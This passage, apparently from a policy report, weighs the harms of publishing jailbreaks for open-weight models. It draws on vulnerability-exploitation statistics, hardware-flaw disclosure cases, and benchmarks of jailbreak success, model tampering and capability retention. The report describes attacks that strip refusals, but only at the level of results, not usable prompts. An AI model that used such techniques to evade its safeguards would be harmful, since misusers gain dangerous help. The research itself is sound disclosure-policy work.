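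The 10-day difference in fixing times could have a similar cause. Kenna counts those times from the flaw's entry in the CVE list, and organizations can't install a patch before the vendor finishes it, so a late patch would make them look slower even if their behavior hadn't changed. The result still counts against the claim that early code speeds up repairs, but it is weak evidence that early code slows them down.

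Kenna also had a commercial interest, since a product that ranks flaws by risk is worth more if exploit code is a strong warning sign. Mitra and Ransbotham used different data and an academic method, and they also found earlier and wider attacks after full disclosure, which makes the direction of Kenna's result more credible. But they did not find more attacks overall, and whether publication does net harm depends on how large its effect is.

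### Exploitation in 2025 and 2026

AI models can now write exploit code, which could shorten the time between a publication and the first attacks. VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells data on exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws cataloged in 2025. The number of flaws with an exploit in the same year rose by 16.5%. Much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which didn't work or was misleading. The number of published exploits is therefore a less reliable guide to what attackers can use than it was when Householder and colleagues did their count.

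The data on attacks show less change. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's full breakdown, below, helps explain the drop. The percentages are shares of the flaws that it first recorded as exploited in each period.

| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
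|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The share exploited within a month barely changed, from 38% to 39%. The median fell because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. That could easily happen without attackers getting faster, because the number of newly published flaws grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, leaving more recent flaws to attack. The number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Garrity also followed 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI and could confirm attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws.

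These figures stop at the end of June 2026, three weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5, so they provide little evidence of what happens when many attackers have models that strong. Evidence of attacks also tends to surface late, and Garrity expects the recent numbers to grow.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, meaning that attackers began exploiting flaws on average a week before the patch was released. Help Net Security reports earlier values of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. Google's estimate doesn't contradict Garrity's median of 80 days, because it is a mean, which early attacks can lower substantially, and it counts from the patch's release instead of from the flaw's publication.

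A negative number also weakens the case for blaming publication, because someone who exploits a flaw before the vendor has patched it may have found it without help. For example, VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so capable criminals evidently write their own.

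Other attackers may still depend on what becomes public later. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed, and three more began exploiting them after the patches shipped. A statistic based on the first attack misses those later groups, and the attackers Shevlane and Dafoe expect a publication to help are the later, less skilled ones. If AI can turn a general description into working code, such attackers may need less from a researcher than before, and withholding the code would then protect people for a shorter time.

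### Products that never get a patch

Arora and colleagues' sample included 77 flaws that the vendor never patched. Attackers used 24% of these, compared with 14% of the whole sample and 20% of flaws in products whose vendors had gone out of business. The numbers are small, with only about 18 of the unpatched flaws attacked, and vendors don't choose at random which flaws to leave unpatched. Still, these cases are closer to that of released weights than anything in the larger studies.

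Attacks on published flaws declined even without a patch. In Arora and colleagues' model, they jump on publication and then fall gradually over the following year. Users may have taken other precautions, or attackers may have moved on to newer flaws. If jailbreaks follow the same course, the illustrative formula in the previous section overstates the harm from a long exposure, because it assumes the same harm every month. But attacks needn't fall to zero. Nearly a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in early 2026 had been public for more than a year before anyone recorded an attack.

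Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that full disclosure left the total volume of attacks unchanged is harder to apply to open-weight models. On their account, full disclosure makes attacks start earlier, and countermeasures then end them sooner. A countermeasure needn't be a patch, so a company that runs an open-weight model behind a filter could see a similar burst of attempts that declines as the filter improves. When misusers run the model on their own computers, publication could still speed up the spread of a jailbreak, but nothing would bring its use to an early end.

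Kenna also compared vendors and found that attackers exploited their flaws at a similar pace, but that the pace of fixing varied enormously. Organizations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and products from SAP, a maker of business software. Over two years, fixes stayed ahead of attacks throughout for Google and Microsoft, but for only three months for the industrial manufacturer Siemens and the website software WordPress. Kenna attributes the faster fixes to automatic updates and well-run disclosure programs. Private copies of an open-weight model are harder to fix than any of these products.

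The 98-day shift and the 10-day delay both compare events before and after a patch, so they have no counterpart for such copies. People usually conclude from these figures that researchers should hold back exploit code until the patch is out. Kenna would like researchers to wait longer, so that organizations have time to install the patch, and it praises Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, for adding 30 days for this reason. The closest parallel for an open-weight model is to wait until the main inference providers have installed filters before publishing a jailbreak.

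The association between published code and heavier attacks doesn't depend on a patch in the same way. Kenna attributes it to people adding the code to hacking tools, which makes attacks easy to repeat on a large scale. Working prompts could make jailbreaks easy to repeat in the same way, which supports leaving the prompts out of a paper even when it describes the method.

The 15-fold figure shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks. Many people who misuse open-weight models can use a modified model instead of a jailbreak, whereas an attacker trying to break into a company's server has no such ready substitute for an exploit. Sensors and honeypots also record only attacks on other people's machines, so similar counts for jailbreaks would miss all private use.

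## Published flaws in locks, cards, cars and chips that could not be patched

Vendors eventually patch most of the software flaws behind those statistics. A company that has sold a lock or a smart card usually can't patch it, because the flaw is in an object the customer already owns. The six real products below had flaws that could not be patched, like the medical implant in Kohno and colleagues' thought experiment, but attackers had something to gain from each of these flaws.

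### Master-keyed locks (2003)

Many offices, dormitories and apartment buildings use locks that open with their own key and with a master key that fits every door. In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, worked out how someone with the key to a single lock could make the master key. He warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that the method took little skill, left no evidence, and could be fully prevented only by giving up master keys.

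Blaze finished the research in the fall and spent the next few months quietly sending it to people in the lock trade, the police and the security profession. Then a draft leaked onto the internet. Schwartz (2003) reported in the New York Times article *Master Key Copying Revealed* that AT&T decided it could no longer keep the flaw secret and alerted police forces across the country. Blaze put the full paper online in January 2003.

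The reaction came from locksmiths rather than a court. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes an inbox full of angry letters, most of which said both that everyone already knew about the flaw and that it was far too dangerous to publish. These complaints are easier to reconcile than Blaze allowed, because "everyone" meant locksmiths. Lloyd Seliber, who trained locksmiths for the lock maker Schlage, told Schwartz that he taught the technique in his classes and that it had worked for 150 years. Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised the police, replied that security managers had never heard of it.

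Some attackers were likely to know the method even if it had never been published, while the people who needed to defend buildings were not. Shevlane and Dafoe call this likelihood "counterfactual possession". Several of Blaze's acquaintances recalled making master keys to their college dorms, but a landlord had little chance of learning about the risk before buying the locks. For a flaw that can't be patched, this is about as strong as the case for publication can be.

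Some burglars may not have known the technique already. Tobias gave instructions and materials to a 15-year-old, who made a working master key. Windle's *Key Control Gains New Urgency* quoted a director at the lock maker Medeco who thought making one was harder than Blaze suggested, because it took some locksmithing knowledge and was more difficult with better locks. The teenager's success shows that the technique was easy to follow with an expert's help. It doesn't show whether he could have discovered the technique himself, and if he couldn't, he was in the Goldilocks zone.

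Nobody knows how much crime followed publication. An intruder with a copied master key leaves no sign of forced entry, so police records probably wouldn't show a rise in such burglaries, or how common they were before.

Each building's owner was responsible for replacing the locks. Resistant designs existed in 2003, but builders often chose the cheaper option, even though Seliber said that harder-to-copy keys would add only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a door. More than two decades later, Blaze wrote that he had no regrets, and that he still makes friends who live in master-keyed apartments change the lock.

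### The Mifare Classic card (2008)

The Mifare Classic is a contactless chip that Philips launched in 1994 and its spin-off NXP continued to sell. By 2008 the manufacturer had sold two billion cards containing it. Travelers used them to pay fares in London and the Netherlands, and banks, ministries and military bases used them to control entry. The chip relied on a secret cipher that no independent expert had reviewed. In *The Fall of a Tiny Star*, Garcia and Jacobs (2016) describe how their group at Radboud University in Nijmegen broke it.

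Others were doing similar work at about the same time. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented a partial analysis at a hackers' conference in Berlin, but withheld some findings for fear of legal action. According to *NXP Statements* (2008), NXP had concluded by March 2008 that two research groups had recovered the cipher and developed practical attacks.

On Friday, March 7, 2008, the Nijmegen group cloned a card and opened a secured door at the university. The university's chairman informed the government that day, and two government cryptographers came to check the attack on Saturday. Over the weekend the authorities tightened entry procedures at sensitive buildings. NXP learned of the attack on Sunday. On Wednesday the researchers warned the public but withheld the technical details.

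NXP was unhappy to be told second, but the order made sense because the manufacturer couldn't repair cards already in people's wallets, while a ministry could post guards at its doors. Someone reporting a jailbreak of an open-weight model might similarly contact the large inference providers as early as they contact the developer.

The group planned to publish the details after about six months. Garcia and Jacobs concede that this was too short to replace all the cards, but they thought it long enough for organizations to review their security and add other protections. NXP wanted them to wait until 2010. The two sides disagreed about whether an embargo on a flaw that can't be patched should give defenders time to replace the product or only to work around the flaw.

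NXP asked a court in Arnhem to ban the paper, and sued both the university and the group's leader, Bart Jacobs, personally. It argued that publication would violate its intellectual property rights and help criminals. On July 18 the judge refused the ban. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the judge reasoned that restricting freedom of expression requires a convincingly demonstrated and pressing social need, and that any damage would come from NXP's deficient chip, not from the article. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) stressed that it had informed the government and NXP confidentially and had withheld details since March.

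This was a preliminary ruling by one Dutch judge, and the delay was probably part of the reason he found that the researchers had taken due care. A researcher who had published everything in March might have fared worse. The researchers also needed the university to accept the risk of a lawsuit. Its leaders feared damages claims of hundreds of millions, which would have been enough to close it. Garcia and Jacobs recall that the judge seemed easier to convince than the university's board.

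The paper appeared in October 2008 with the complete cipher. A separate paper by Nohl and colleagues had withheld one component that July, so the component stayed secret for only a little over two months after that publication. The Nijmegen group did withhold a video of three members traveling in London on an Oyster card whose balance they had altered.

In a statement quoted by Out-Law, NXP had said that using the cipher in an attack still took considerable expertise, but would take little if attack software and equipment reached the public. Such software soon appeared. A minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that programs and instructions for manipulating the Dutch card had been online since late 2008 or early 2009. Researchers also built on the paper, including the Nijmegen group itself, which developed a stronger attack after companies that installed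 card systems dismissed the first one as impractical.

Even so, recorded fraud stayed low for years. Early on, a government letter to the Tweede Kamer reported only one case, a broadcaster's card that the university had helped to alter by one cent. *Rapportage Fraude met de OV-chipkaart* (Nelemans, 2011), a report by the director of the company that ran the Dutch card, counted only a few suspicious cards in 2010. Nearly all were system errors, and one led to a prosecution.

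Those counts depend on the operator's ability to spot fraud. In January 2011 journalists tested that ability by traveling on manipulated cards. Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group, says in *Problems with OV-chipcard persist as ever* that the system missed many of them. The group adds that a computer magazine had declined to share the software it used, but that others soon distributed it anyway.

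The best available estimate of the possible loss comes from the transport companies. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (2011), a letter from the Dutch infrastructure minister to parliament, reports their forecast of at most €750,000 a month, or €9 million a year. That is less than half a percent of the more than €2 billion that passengers paid. The companies had an interest in a reassuring figure because they wanted to finish introducing the card. The accounting firm PwC judged the estimate adequate, but couldn't check how much fraud would remain after the planned countermeasures because the operator hadn't yet specified that amount.

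Garcia and Jacobs report that by early 2014 the operator was detecting and blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, but they still considered fraud much lower than under the old paper tickets. According to Nelemans, the share of passengers in Rotterdam traveling without paying fell from 10–12% to 3.3% after the card was introduced. Gates probably explain much of the drop, but a card with a broken cipher could still be an improvement on what it replaced.

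Losses stayed manageable mainly because an altered card has to go through the operator's equipment. Card readers sent about 4.5 million transactions a day to a central system, which checked them for irregularities and put suspect cards on a blocklist. The list reached buses more slowly than station gates, because many buses connected only at the depot. London's transport authority promised to disable cloned cards within 24 hours. In *Hacking Mifare Transport Cards*, Schneier (2008) thought the flaw was far more serious for companies that used the chip in door passes. A forged pass does its damage the first time it opens a door, and no fare goes missing to reveal the forgery.

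Replacing the cards has taken almost twenty years. In 2008 a Dutch research institute advised replacing them within two years. In January 2011 a member of the Dutch lower house complained that nearly ten million were in use and that the operator still hadn't chosen a new chip. The Netherlands then moved to a revised Mifare Classic that blocked one fast attack but kept the weak cipher. Mobility Payments reports that the Dutch card will be retired at the end of 2027, at an estimated replacement cost of €100 million to €150 million. In July 2026, RefugeeHelp's *OVpay* gave the same retirement date.

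The chip has lasted just as well elsewhere. In *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, Meijer and Verdult (2015) described it as still the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab found compatible cards in many hotels in the US, Europe and India.

### The Megamos car immobilizer (2013)

An immobilizer stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects the chip in the right key. Flavio Garcia, by then at the University of Birmingham, and Roel Verdult and Barış Ege in Nijmegen found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a cipher used in the keys of Volkswagen, Audi, Porsche and several other makes. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their paper at a security conference.

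Volkswagen went to the High Court in London, and this time the judge sided with the company. On June 25, 2013, Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction against publishing the paper in full. The researchers had recovered the cipher from a program for locksmiths and mechanics that had been on sale online since 2009. The judge thought the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher from a doubtful source, so publishing it could be a breach of confidence. He recognized the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

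The paper came out in August 2015, after the parties settled, with one sentence removed. The injunction had kept the academic analysis from car owners, insurers and other researchers for two years, but it couldn't withdraw the program that already contained the cipher, so it withheld much less from a well-equipped thief than from the public.

It is hard to tell how many thieves exploited the flaw before or after 2015, because thieves have several electronic ways into a car and theft statistics seldom record which one they used. Manufacturers could put better chips into new models, but fixing an older car required new keys and parts, so most of the vulnerable cars stayed in use until they wore out.

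The English and Dutch rulings, which appear to conflict, dealt with different facts. In the NXP case, the researchers had analyzed the cards themselves, while in the Volkswagen case, the cipher came from somebody else's program. Neither decision sets a general rule that a flaw without a patch must stay secret or that researchers may always publish it.

### BadUSB (2014)

Karsten Nohl, who had earlier worked on the Mifare chip, and his colleague Jakob Lell showed in August 2014 that an attacker could tamper with the built-in software of common USB devices. A memory stick altered this way could attack the computer it was plugged into, and ordinary virus scanners wouldn't detect it. Nohl said he had warned a Taiwanese manufacturer, which denied that the attack was possible.

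Nohl and Lell demonstrated the flaw at the Black Hat security conference but withheld their code because they saw no quick way to repair devices already in use. Less than two months later, researchers Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson reproduced some of the work on one company's chips and released their code. They wanted to pressure manufacturers, and thought that intelligence agencies and other well-funded attackers might already have the capability.

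Both decisions were defensible on their own assumptions, but together they illustrate the unilateralist's curse. The more cautious team could withhold only its own code. Once it had shown that the attack worked and roughly where the weakness lay, the details would stay secret only if every other capable team made the same choice.

In January 2022 the FBI warned that the criminal group FIN7 had been mailing malicious USB devices to American companies. Attackers can also buy hardware made for this purpose, so the devices may not have been based on the code released in 2014, and the warning is weak evidence that the release did harm. There was no general recall, but some manufacturers began to protect the built-in software of new devices, and cautious employers restricted what staff could plug in.

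### The checkm8 flaw in iPhones (2019)

An iPhone starts from a small program in its boot ROM, memory that Apple cannot rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. On September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, working code that exploits a flaw in that program. The flaw affected hundreds of millions of phones, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X.

There was no embargo, and delaying publication for coordinated disclosure would have achieved little because Apple had already removed the flaw from the chips in its 2018 phones. An attacker had to have the phone in hand and connect it to a computer, and the effect disappeared when the phone restarted. On most of the affected models, the attack also did not reveal the owner's passcode.

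Within two months, developers had built checkm8 into an easy-to-use tool that let people remove Apple's restrictions from their own phones. Companies that extract data from phones for the police also adopted checkm8. Whether that counts as misuse depends on whose phone it is and who is judging. Apple couldn't fix the vulnerable phones, which went out of use as their owners bought newer ones.

### Kia and Hyundai cars (2021–2023)

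The last flaw was the lack of an immobilizer in many of the cheaper cars that Kia and Hyundai sold in the US for years. Most other manufacturers had made immobilizers standard. Teenagers in Milwaukee were stealing the cars in large numbers by 2021, and in 2022 videos showing how to do it spread across the country on TikTok and other platforms. Nobody discovered the flaw in a laboratory, there was no private report or embargo, and a viewer needed hardly any skill to steal a car.

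The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found that theft claims for Hyundai and Kia cars rose more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023. In February 2023 the US road-safety regulator announced free anti-theft software for about 8.3 million of the cars and linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. The institute later reported that cars with the software had a theft-claim rate 53% lower than similar cars without it.

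The fix therefore seems to have worked reasonably well on cars that received it. Some of the difference may come from the owners, since people who take a car to the dealer for an upgrade may also park it more carefully. Dealers had to update each car individually, so millions remained exposed long after the fix existed.

This is the clearest case of harm from spreading a technique, and also the one that least resembles research. The videos contained no new analysis for defenders and gave manufacturers no time to prepare. They gave complete instructions to a huge audience, many of whom had probably never considered stealing a car. In the illustrative formula earlier in this report, they raised both the number of would-be misusers and the share able to act.

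### Comparing the cases with a copied model

| Case | Access an attacker needs | Skill needed once details were public | How the product is replaced | How long details stayed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master-keyed locks | One lock and its key | Low, though lock makers disputed it | Building by building | A few months |
| Mifare Classic | A card or a card reader | High, then low once software spread | Almost 20 years for the Dutch transit card | Seven months |
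| Megamos | The car or its key, at close range | High | As older cars leave the road | Two years under the injunction |
| BadUSB | A device the victim plugs in | Moderate | As people buy new devices | Under two months |
| checkm8 | The phone itself | Low with a packaged tool | As people buy new phones | No delay |
| Kia and Hyundai | The car | Very low | Software update, car by car | No delay |

These six cases are not a representative sample, because people remember them for the lawsuits, press coverage or surges in theft that followed. If researchers told only the manufacturer about a flaw and nobody else ever found it, the case would be missing from this list, so the list makes secrecy look less durable than it is. It may also leave out publications that caused harm that drew little attention.

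No one can also observe what would have happened to the same product without publication. The low fraud on Dutch transit cards could mean that the paper was harmless, that the warning gave the operator time to improve its checks, or that free bus rides aren't worth the trouble to most criminals. The Kia figures include a comparison group for the fix but not for the videos, since no similar group of American cities went without them.

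The need for physical access is the biggest difference between these cases and jailbreaks. Every attacker had to get near a door, a card, a phone or a car, which limited the number of attacks and created some risk of arrest. But someone can try a jailbreak on a company's chatbot from another country, and a person with a downloaded model doesn't have to approach anyone. A low rate of misuse in the physical cases is therefore poor evidence that publishing a jailbreak is safe.

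Ownership of the flawed object also matters. The owner of a Kia wants it to be secure. A passenger who alters a transit card, an iPhone owner who removes Apple's restrictions and someone who runs an open-weight model at home are all working on their own property. The transit operator could still catch the passenger because the card is useless until a reader accepts it, and a deployer with a filter is in much the same position as the operator. The iPhone owner and the person with a private copy of a model need nobody's approval, so the central checks that helped the Dutch railways so much can't stop them.

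Using a published attack takes less skill when the publication provides something that works rather than describing a method. The Mifare paper was mathematical, and ordinary people could not use it until someone wrote software for it. Viewers could use the method in the Kia videos directly. A working jailbreak prompt is closer to the videos, because a reader can copy it. But the first public software appeared within months of the Mifare paper, at a time when people had to write the software themselves. Today's AI models could shorten that interval considerably.

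All six products do get replaced, though slowly, as phones break, cars rust and cards expire. A model file doesn't wear out and is almost free to copy. Honest users will still move to newer, better models, perhaps faster than the Dutch replaced their transit cards, so within a few years most deployers may have stopped using the models that a given jailbreak works on.

Details of a flaw rarely stayed secret once outsiders knew the flaw existed. Blaze's draft leaked, a second team published BadUSB code, and card software spread despite a magazine's refusal to share it. The Megamos injunction lasted two years but blocked only the paper. A jailbreak is probably even harder to keep secret, because looking for one takes no special equipment. The Nijmegen researchers made the most of a short delay because within a day they had told the people who guarded the doors, which left time to post extra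 guards. A researcher who withholds a jailbreak for a few months without contacting the main inference providers delays publication but gives them no chance to add safeguards.

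## Tests of what a published jailbreak adds for an attacker

How much a published jailbreak helps an attacker depends on their other ways to get the same help, such as an older jailbreak, a modified copy of the model, a paid service that runs one, or a web search. Attacker uplift is therefore the value of their best option after publication minus the value of their best option before it, with each option valued net of the effort it takes.

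Suppose that, after subtracting effort, a jailbroken model gives a misuser 70 points' worth of help, a modified copy gives 65 and a web search gives 20. Publishing the jailbreak adds 5 points for someone who can get the modified copy, and 50 for someone who can only search the web. A researcher who compares the jailbroken model with the same model refusing would record a gain of 70 points for both people. Most tests make this comparison, so they give only an upper limit on the uplift.

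### Known jailbreaks against eight models

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. Each model received every request in plain words, and then again after it had been rewritten with jailbreaks that were already known. The team ran twelve jailbreaks but dropped one from the analysis because their automated judge couldn't assess it properly.

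Over the remaining eleven, unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average rise was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so if each model counts equally, the average for the five larger ones must have been roughly zero. The share of unsafe answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose 3.3 points under attack, but Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when the team asked them directly.

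A model can score as safer under attack without being robust. It may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse, which is a real defense, or it may fail to understand the rewritten request. The judge may also miss harmful content in a disguised answer. The MLCommons results don't show which of these explanations apply.

The jailbreaks made the most difference where models almost always refused a plain request. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. For sexual content, which started with the highest rate, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The starting rates come from small samples, though, since 24 requests to each of eight models give only 192 answers, and 1.56% is three of them.

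The judge's errors are a bigger problem. When MLCommons checked the judge against human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The share of safe answers it flagged must have been lower in the main test, because otherwise it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, about twice as many as it did. The answers in the check all came from jailbreak attempts and were probably harder to classify than most. The judge's error rate in the main test is therefore unknown, and the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages.

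MLCommons also couldn't reproduce some of the success rates in the papers that introduced these jailbreaks. Some researchers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require the answer to fulfill the harmful request. Some of the techniques are several years old, and newer models resist them better. The success rate in a paper's abstract may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker will get from the technique a year later on a different model.

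### Average attacks and best attacks

A test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, seems to contradict the MLCommons result. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked Moonshot's newest model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When the researchers added the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

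Most of the conflict arises because MLCommons averaged over eleven techniques, while FAR.AI reported the best result it could get. If one technique always worked and the other ten never did, the average success rate would be 9%, but an attacker who knew which one to use would succeed every time. The actual spread in the MLCommons test was less extreme. The two most effective families of technique produced unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while four others did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models that came out safer under attack, complied with 98–100% of requests when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) chose the attacks in *Security Stress Test*.

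A publication can therefore add something even when the average jailbreak is weak, because it tells attackers which technique works on which model.

The attacker's level of control also differed between the tests. In the MLCommons test, the attacker could write only a single message. The Kimi technique requires control over more than the user's message. Someone running the weights has that control, and so do some customers of inference providers, but a person typing into a bank's chatbot usually doesn't. The 99.4% figure therefore applies mainly to people with more access to the model than an ordinary chatbot user, and some of them could use a modified copy instead.

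*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers with full access. The researchers tried nine ways of tampering with each of 21 open-weight models, searching through 40 settings for every combination. An automated judge scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The researchers counted only tampered versions that were still useful, meaning they had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Further training weakened some refusals even when the material was harmless, so a company that customizes an open-weight model may accidentally remove part of its protection.

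| Test | What the attacker controls | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, known jailbreaks | One message | Average over all techniques and models | Unsafe answers up from 11.08% to 18.65% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | The message and some other inputs | Best result | Compliance up from 0.3% to as much as 99.4% |
| 21 models, tampering | The whole model | Best result for each model | Harmfulness above 0.74 out of 1 for every model |

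The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as some of the most popular open-weight models. This is generous, because none had more than about 8 billion parameters and five were versions of a single Llama model with extra defenses. Those defenses mostly failed. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defense got only about 18% on the knowledge test even before any tampering, compared with 45% for the original.

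Preliminary runs on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave harmfulness scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone didn't protect them. But the study has no results for any model close in size to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. For models that people can run on ordinary or rented hardware, the results suggest that counterfactual possession is high, at least among people who know how to tamper with a model or where to download a tampered one. The largest models may be different, because few people can retrain them but anyone with an account at an inference provider can send them a prompt. A published jailbreak could therefore add more for a very large model than for a small one, even if it worked equally well on both.

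### Willing answers and useful answers

All the percentages so far measure whether a model complies, but an attacker also needs the answer to be right. MLCommons counts an answer as unsafe if it gives actionable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable, so an answer that approves of a crime but explains nothing still counts. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their 10% limit and looked only for maximum harmfulness, Qwen3-8B agreed to almost any request, but its score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

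Checking whether an answer about weapons is correct takes expertise and creates risks of its own. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by making models refuse questions that are easy to mark, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and compared the answers with those of the original model:

Jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

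A model whose accuracy drops from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. In the experiments, mainly on Llama 3.1 models, some jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92% and others barely reduced it, even when they were equally good at getting the model to answer.

This finding seemed to offer some protection, since an attacker might break a model and get only poor advice. That protection looks weaker for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and scored the models' answers to science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. This is partly because many jailbreaks disguise the request, and weaker models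 have trouble working out what it is.

These are hosted models, and most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers, so the figures may not carry over exactly to a typical published jailbreak on an open-weight model. Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without trained refusals fell 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. An attacker who wants a fact probably loses little by using a jailbreak, but one who wants a model to do a long project may still do better with modified weights.

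Even a perfect jailbreak can't get more out of a model than the model can do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, express this as a product:

Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the increase in a model's effective capability (its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy) when someone removes its safeguards. In a hypothetical example, two models each comply with 5% of dangerous requests before the safeguards are removed and 95% afterwards. If one answers 40% of questions correctly, its effective capability rises from 0.02 to 0.38. If the other answers 80% correctly, its effective capability rises from 0.04 to 0.76, so its gap is twice as wide even though both models refused equally often.

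Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models scored higher on questions about hazardous biology, and the gap widened with size. The scores somewhat overstate small models' knowledge, because each question has four options and guessing alone would get about 25% right. The test also measures only knowledge, and carrying out an attack takes much more than answering exam questions correctly.

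### The worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to 0% without hurting its general ability. They then trained it further on biology and on cybersecurity.

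On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the expert baseline. The modified model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. A good jailbreak could also remove refusals, without any training.

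The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so a jailbreak had no refusals to remove. Further training barely improved the model, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints.

Overall, the modified model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group judged the modified model below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, which limits what a jailbreak of gpt-oss in particular could add.

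OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer because it was deciding whether to release its own product, but the study was more demanding than a test of refusals would have been. Wallace and colleagues also admit that they may not have brought out the model's full abilities. They compared their modified model with unmodified competitors, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was.

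The reassuring result is dated because it depended on what one model could do in 2025. British and American government testers later gave Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. This test was different from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the most a jailbreak can yield does seem to have increased. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, so a published jailbreak for that purpose would have added very little.

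A developer can limit what a jailbreak adds by reducing the model's harmful abilities before release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. If that worked, an attacker who gets past the model's refusals will get less help with hacking. Removing a filter wouldn't restore the missing knowledge, although someone with enough data and computing power could try to train it back in.

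### Which attackers gain

The table below combines these results with the levels of detail described at the start of the report. The entries are judgments based on the tests above, not measurements.

| Attacker | Method described in a paper | Working prompts or code | Packaged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that can retrain models | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Person who can run a downloaded model | A little time saved | A few hours saved | A few hours saved |
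| Customer of an inference provider who can't retrain models | Some help, if they can turn the description into prompts | A lot, until the provider blocks it | A lot, until the provider blocks it |
| Person who can only type into someone else's product | Little | A lot, if it works from the chat window and passes the filter | The most, under the same conditions |

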